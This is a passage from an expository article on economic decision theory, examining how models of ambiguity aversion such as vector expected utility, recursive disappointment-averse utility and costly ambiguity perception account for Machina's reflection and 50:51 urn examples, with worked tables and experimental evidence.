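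The two assumptions together rule out the reflected choices f6 and f7, but they do not rule out f1 and f4. Akita and Nakamura include the whole class of uncertainty averse preferences among the models that exclude the 50:51 pattern, but Baillon and colleagues constructed a preference that satisfies both assumptions and still produces it. The following example also works. A person calculates the expected utility of each act on an even split, with i + j = 50½, and on a gloomier estimate, with i + j = 40. The person raises any gloomy figure below 150¾ to that amount, and then values the act at the lower of the two results:

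| Act | Even split | Gloomier estimate | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 151 | 151 | 151 |
| f2 | 151½ | 141 | 150¾ |
| f3 | 150½ | 140 | 150½ |
| f4 | 151 | 130 | 150¾ |

This rule has the general form above and values any act with known odds at its expected utility, yet it ranks f1 above f2 and f4 above f3. The earlier argument against variational preferences does not apply to it because the rule values f2 only ¼ above f3, although f2's expected utility is 1 higher under every prior. There is little room for such exceptions, since with these utilities f3 must be worth at least 150 and f2 less than 151, while neighbouring payoffs are 101 apart. The rule is also contrived, and it proves only that the choices are logically possible.

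Maxmin and α-maxmin rule out choosing f1 over f2 and f4 over f3 because of a different condition, certainty independence. It requires the ranking of two acts to stay the same when a person mixes both, in the same proportion, with the same sure outcome. Akita and Nakamura show the conflict using two more acts, g and h. Act g pays $12,000 if the ball bears a 1 or a 2, act h pays $12,000 if it bears a 1 or a 3, and both pay nothing otherwise. In utilities, f1 is one third g and two thirds a sure outcome, and f2 is the same mixture with h in place of g. A preference for f1 over f2 therefore implies a preference for g over h. Now f3 is two thirds g and one third h, while f4 has the proportions reversed. Since g has known odds, mixing it with h provides no hedge, so f3 must be better than f4 because it contains more of g.

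Akita and Nakamura apply this to dual-self expected utility, a model in which the person has several sets of priors and values each act at its lowest expected utility under the set that makes this highest. The model satisfies certainty independence but can violate uncertainty aversion. In their example, the person can resolve the ambiguity about either half of the urn, but not both. With utilities of 0, 100 and 200, f6 and f7 are each worth 100, and f5 and f8 are each worth 75. The model therefore allows the common choices in the reflection example, but it still rules out choosing both f1 and f4.

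A model can drop Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion axiom and still allow for ambiguity aversion. Under another definition, by Ghirardato and Marinacci, people are ambiguity averse if they are more averse to ambiguity than some person who follows SEU. *Machina's Reflection Example and VEU Preferences* (Siniscalchi, 2008) shows that Siniscalchi's vector expected utility model can produce the choice of f6 together with f7 while meeting this definition, but not if it must satisfy Schmeidler's axiom, which is stricter within that model.

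## Models that fit the choices and what they give up

Several models can produce the choices f6 and f7 alongside Ellsberg's choices. Each gives up an assumption that the failed models share. Most can also produce the opposite choices, f5 and f8, if one changes a parameter or a belief, so they are consistent with what people chose in the experiments but do not predict it.

### A penalty for each source of ambiguity

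Vector expected utility, the model of Siniscalchi, in *Vector expected utility and attitudes toward variation* (2009), starts with an ordinary expected utility based on one set of probabilities and then adjusts it for ambiguity. In the reflection example the natural starting probability is ¼ for each event. There are two sources of ambiguity: the split between 1s and 2s, and the split between 3s and 4s. Siniscalchi measures an act's exposure to the first as (U₁ − U₂)/4, where U₁ and U₂ are the utilities it pays on E₁ and E₂, and its exposure to the second as (U₃ − U₄)/4. The value of the act is

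W(f) = expected utility − ½·v(first exposure) − ½·v(second exposure)

The function v is zero when there is no exposure and positive otherwise, and the sign of the exposure makes no difference. With v(x) = √(1 + |x|) − 1 and utilities of 0, 2 and 4 for $0, $4,000 and $8,000, the acts compare as follows:

| Act | Expected utility | First exposure | Second exposure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f5 | 2 | −½ | ½ | 1.775 |
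| f6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.793 |
| f7 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1.793 |
| f8 | 2 | −½ | ½ | 1.775 |

Because v rises more and more slowly, one large exposure lowers an act's value less than two exposures half its size. This violates uncertainty aversion, because f5 matches an even mixture of f6 and f7 but is worth less than either. The model still satisfies a weaker condition, diversification, under which a mixture of equally good acts must be at least as good as each of them if it removes all uncertainty.

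Siniscalchi notes that the model allows the common choices "but does not force" them. If v rises faster and faster, the same person chooses f5 and f8, and if v(x) = |x|, the person is indifferent.

The 50:51 example restricts v more. With a utility of 6 for $12,000 and even splits as the starting point, the square-root penalty gives f1 to f4 values of about 2.99, 2.78, 2.76 and 2.58, so the person chooses f1 over f2 and f3 over f4. The exposures of f4 are twice those of f3, while the extra ball adds only 0.01 to f4's value. The person chooses f4 only if the penalty almost stops growing once exposure reaches ½. For example, v(x) = 0.1·(1 − e^(−10|x|)) gives 2.99, 2.90, 2.88 and 2.89. A person with this penalty minds being exposed to ambiguity but hardly cares how much. This is close to Machina's own reasoning about the example, but the model doesn't require it.

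### Blavatskyy's coin and urn

The economist Pavlo Blavatskyy, who returned to the subject in *A reflection on the reflection example* (2025), had earlier proposed a variation that he considered fatal to vector expected utility. Blavatskyy (2013), in *Two examples of ambiguity aversion*, combined it with a standard Ellsberg choice, and a draft, Blavatskyy (2012), in *Modeling Ambiguity Aversion as Aversion to Utility Dispersion Caused by Ambiguous Events*, gives the details. Someone tosses a fair coin and draws a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of black and white balls. In the Ellsberg choice, people prefer $4,000 on heads to $4,000 on black. The other choice is between these bets:

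| Bet | Heads, black | Heads, white | Tails, black | Tails, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $0 |
| b2 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $0 |

The payoffs are those of f6 and f5, and Blavatskyy expects people to prefer b1. But suppose the utility of $4,000 is halfway between the utilities of $0 and $8,000. With b2, black guarantees $4,000 and white gives an even chance of $8,000 or nothing, so both colours have the same expected utility and there is no penalty. With b1, black has a higher expected utility than white, so there is a penalty. In the model, anyone who dislikes ambiguity must therefore prefer b2. When $4,000 is not halfway, the model can predict a preference for b1 only if a larger exposure carries a smaller penalty.

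The proof treats colour as a single source of ambiguity. A person who treated colour after heads and colour after tails as separate sources, like the two halves of Machina's urn, could prefer both heads and b1. But they would also penalise a bet that wins on heads with black or tails with white, even though it wins with probability ½ whatever is in the urn.

It is less clear that people would choose b1. Blavatskyy cites the experiment by L'Haridon and Placido as evidence, but their urn had two separate unknown splits. The urn here has only one, and b2 largely cancels it, which gives an ambiguity-averse person a good reason to choose b2. Without a test of these bets, the variation is a weaker objection to vector expected utility than Machina's examples are to CEU.

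### Ambiguity as a lottery over lotteries

Uzi Segal's 1987 recursive model treats an ambiguous act as a two-stage lottery. The first stage determines what is in the urn, and the second determines which ball is drawn. For each possible composition of the urn, the person finds the sure sum that is as good as the act, and then uses the same rule to value the lottery over these sums. Dillenberger and Segal (2015) show in *Recursive Ambiguity and Machina's Examples* that the model can fit both examples.

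The rule cannot be expected utility, because the two stages would then collapse into one and ambiguity would not matter. Dillenberger and Segal use Faruk Gul's model of disappointment aversion, in which outcomes worse than the lottery's own value V get extra weight. With utility equal to money,

V = [sum of p·x for outcomes x of at least V + (1 + β)·(sum of p·x for outcomes below V)] / [1 + β·(probability of an outcome below V)]

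where p is the probability of outcome x. They set β = 0.2. For the 50:51 example, they suppose that the person believes there are 25 balls with a 1 and 25 with a 2, and that the other 51 balls are equally likely to be all 3s or all 4s. In thousands of dollars, f1 is then worth (50·8 + 1.2·51·4)/(50 + 1.2·51) = 5.80, and the four acts compare as follows:

| Act | If all 51 are 3s | If all 51 are 4s | Value of the act |
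|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 5.80 | 5.80 | 5.80 |
| f2 | 6.87 | 4.86 | 5.77 |
| f3 | 6.70 | 4.50 | 5.50 |
| f4 | 7.81 | 3.60 | 5.51 |

The person therefore chooses f1 by a margin of about $26 and f4 by about $16. These margins depend on β. With the same beliefs, a person with β = 0.05 chooses f2 and f4, and one with β = 0.6 chooses f1 and f3.

In the reflection example, changing the assumed beliefs can reverse the predicted choice. Dillenberger and Segal suppose that one half of the urn is split evenly and the other 10 to 40, with all four arrangements equally likely. Then f6 is worth about $3,745 and f5 about $3,744. If instead both halves are split 10 to 40, each independently in either direction, f5 is worth about $3,745 and f6 only $3,687. The person then chooses f5 and f8, the less common pair. The description of the urn gives no reason to expect that only one half is uneven, so the model's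 fit to the common choices depends heavily on the assumed beliefs.

Some independent evidence supports giving up expected utility under risk. In the Allais paradox (1953), many people violate expected utility across two choices between lotteries with known odds. Dillenberger and Segal also cite an experiment by Yoram Halevy (2007) in which about 40% of subjects had preferences consistent with the recursive model.

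### Machina's later problems

In *Ambiguity Aversion with Three or More Outcomes* (2014), Machina proposed further choices between bets that CEU must treat as equally good. One involves a slightly bent coin, whose favoured side is unknown, and an urn with two balls, each black or white. In the first bet, a white ball pays nothing, while a black ball wins $8,000 with heads and loses $8,000 with tails. In the second, heads pays nothing, while tails wins $8,000 with a white ball and loses $8,000 with a black one. Machina thought an ambiguity-averse person could prefer the first bet, because winning or losing then depends on the coin, whose odds are almost known.

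The recursive model predicts this choice when the chance of heads is 45% or 55% and the balls are as likely to match as to differ. It predicts the opposite choice when the chance of heads is 25% or 75% and the balls almost certainly differ. The model therefore allows either choice, and its prediction depends on which is more uncertain, the chance of heads or whether the balls match.

In the upper/lower tail problem, the model disagrees with Machina. An urn holds one red ball and two others, each black or white. Let C be the sure sum that a person finds as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing:

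| Bet | Red | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | $100 | $0 | C |
| H | $0 | C | $100 |

With L the ambiguity concerns the two lower payoffs, and with H the two higher ones. Machina suggested that ambiguity-averse people might prefer H. But in the recursive model with β = 0.2, a disappointment-averse person who considers two black balls as likely as two white ones prefers L, because the value of H varies more. If both unknown balls are black, L is worth $29.41 and H $28.41. If both are white, L is worth $61.50 and H $62.50. If there is one of each, both bets are worth C, which is $45.45.

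Chen and Schonger (2019) point out in *Testing Axiomatizations of Ambiguity Aversion* that the problem tests expected utility as much as ambiguity aversion. If an even chance of $100 replaces C, both bets have the same probability of winning $100 whatever the urn contains: 1/3 with two black balls, 1/2 with one of each and 2/3 with two white balls. Anyone who follows expected utility when the odds are known and values a bet by its worth under each possible content of the urn must therefore be indifferent between L and H.

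They ran this version online, with 20 red balls and 40 of unknown colour. L was chosen by 58% of 213 people in one session and 64% of 432 in a second. Both results go against Machina's conjecture and agree with the recursive model, provided that people evaluate the coin toss and the draw separately. But L also pays the certain $100 on the colour whose number people know, which may be enough to attract them.

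In a laboratory study with 91 people, Chen and Schonger kept C as a sure sum. Each person received a sealed envelope containing an amount X and stated, for every possible X, whether they would take X or the even chance, and whether they would take L or H with X in place of C. Asking people directly for their C would have tempted them to overstate it, since a higher C improves both bets. Only 12 said they were indifferent at their own C, and L was again more popular than H. People whose answers to an Allais question were consistent with expected utility were indifferent more often, as expected if the problem tests expected utility.

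Most people who switched bets went from L to H as X rose. Chen and Schonger count this in favour of the recursive model, but their analysis implies that a maxmin person also switches in this direction, though exactly at C. Of the 43 people whose switching point they compared with C, 20 switched at about their C and 23 did not. The evidence against the failed models is therefore clearer than the evidence for disappointment aversion.

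### Paying to narrow the priors

Akita and Nakamura keep expected utility under risk but, like Siniscalchi, give up uncertainty aversion. In their model of costly ambiguity perception, the person values an act by the maxmin rule but first chooses the set of priors. A smaller set makes the worst case less bad but costs more, perhaps because it takes more thought:

W(f) = max over M of [min over P in M of EU(f, P) − c(M)]

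Here c(M) is the cost of the set M. In their treatment of the reflection example, the payoffs have utilities of 0, 100 and 200, and the person can reduce the doubt about each half of the urn separately. Let r and s be the shares of doubt that remain about the first and second halves. When a share is 1, the half may divide in any way, and when it is 0, the person treats the half as evenly divided. Then

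W(f5) = 100 − min over r and s of [25r + 25s + cost]

W(f6) = 100 − min over r and s of [50s + cost]

Suppose removing all doubt about one half costs 20, and removing part of it costs proportionally less. With f6, the person pays 20 to avoid a loss of 50, which leaves 80. With f5, the person pays 20 twice to avoid two losses of 25, which leaves 60. By symmetry, f7 is worth 80 and f8 is worth 60.

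The same costs also produce Machina's choices in the 50:51 example. With utilities of 0, 101, 202 and 303, the values of f1 to f4 are 151, 111½, 110½ and 111. The person has no doubt to remove with f1, but with each of the other acts incurs a cost of 40 to treat both halves as evenly divided. The extra ball then gives f4 a slightly higher value than f3. Akita and Nakamura credit Payró and colleagues (2026) with observing that one ambiguity-averse person can make both sets of choices. In Payró and colleagues' independently developed model, the person chooses a capacity at a cost and then applies CEU. CEU can therefore be part of a successful model if the capacity may change from act to act.

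This explanation comes closer to a prediction than the previous two. Akita and Nakamura prove that, with the sets of priors in their example, f5 is never better than f6 if the cost of narrowing doubt is the same for both halves and rises as doubt shrinks. If that cost is low enough, f6 is strictly better. But this requires that the person can narrow the doubt about each half separately. The general model includes maxmin as the case where only one set of priors is available, and maxmin allows f5 with f8. Sinander (2025) studied a stricter special case in which the person can choose only single priors. It rules out a strict preference for f5 with f8 under symmetric information, but it cannot produce Ellsberg's choices.

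The costs in the example above do not grow with the stakes, so if all utilities shrank to two-fifths of their size or less, removing doubt would no longer be worthwhile and the preference for f6 would disappear. An experiment could check this prediction.

The model also implies that a person dislikes tossing a coin to choose between ambiguous acts. If a coin decides between f6 and f7 before the draw, both halves of the urn matter to the person, who values the toss at 60 but each act alone at 80. Akita and Nakamura know of no experiment that tests this. Earlier studies of randomisation used two-colour urns, which have only one unknown.

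### Related models and a possible test

In *On the Ellsberg and Machina paradoxes*, Sharpe (2023) separates the chances that the known facts guarantee from those that a person adds by judgement. The person counts guaranteed payoffs in full but discounts uncertain gains using a function φ. In thousands of dollars, f5 is worth 2 + φ(2) and f6 is worth 2 + ½·φ(4), so the person prefers f6 if φ(4) is more than twice φ(2) and f5 if it is less.

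In the 50:51 example, f1 beats f2 if φ(2) is below 1.98, and f4 beats f3 if φ(4) exceeds φ(2) by more than 1.98. The values φ(2) = 1.80 and φ(4) = 3.79 satisfy both conditions. As with vector expected utility, the person must discount the first uncertain $2,000 noticeably and the next $2,000 hardly at all. Sharpe's model permits either pair of choices in the reflection example, but because the two conditions together make φ(4) more than twice φ(2), it predicts that anyone who chooses f1 and f4 will also choose f6 and f7. An experimenter could test this by giving both examples to the same people.

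In the expected uncertain utility theory of Gul and Pesendorfer (2014), the person assigns a utility to the range between the worst and best payoffs on each event of known probability. For f6 the ranges are $4,000 to $4,000 and $0 to $8,000, and for f5 they are $4,000 to $8,000 and $0 to $4,000. Suppose the person values a range at its midpoint, minus $1,000 if it is $4,000 wide and minus $1,500 if it is $8,000 wide. Then f6 is worth $3,250 and f5 is worth $3,000. If the penalty for the wider range were more than $2,000, f5 would be worth more than f6, so this theory also allows the common choices without requiring them.

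With the penalties just given, the theory fits both of the coin-and-urn choices, because $4,000 on heads is worth $2,000 and $4,000 on black $1,000, while b1 is worth $3,250 and b2 $3,000. Blavatskyy claimed in the 2012 draft that an earlier version of the theory could not fit both, but overlooked such cases by assuming that the utility of ranges follows one pattern at all payoffs. In the abstract of the 2013 article, Blavatskyy names only vector expected utility and a model by Robert Nau as facing the difficulty.

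*A Bayesian approach to the Machina paradox* (Joffily and van de Laar, 2025) attributes the choices in both Ellsberg's and Machina's examples to pessimistic prior beliefs about unobserved outcomes. Its model predicts that ambiguity aversion in the reflection example is stronger when the middle payoff is closer to the worst payoff than to the best, and that the opposite holds for people who seek ambiguity.

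Varying the middle payoff could help distinguish the models. In the worked examples of vector expected utility and costly ambiguity perception, the advantage of f6 over f5 is the same whether the middle payoff is a quarter or three quarters of the way from the lowest payoff to the highest in utility. The experimenter would first have to measure each person's utility for money, because a payoff halfway in dollars may not be halfway in utility.
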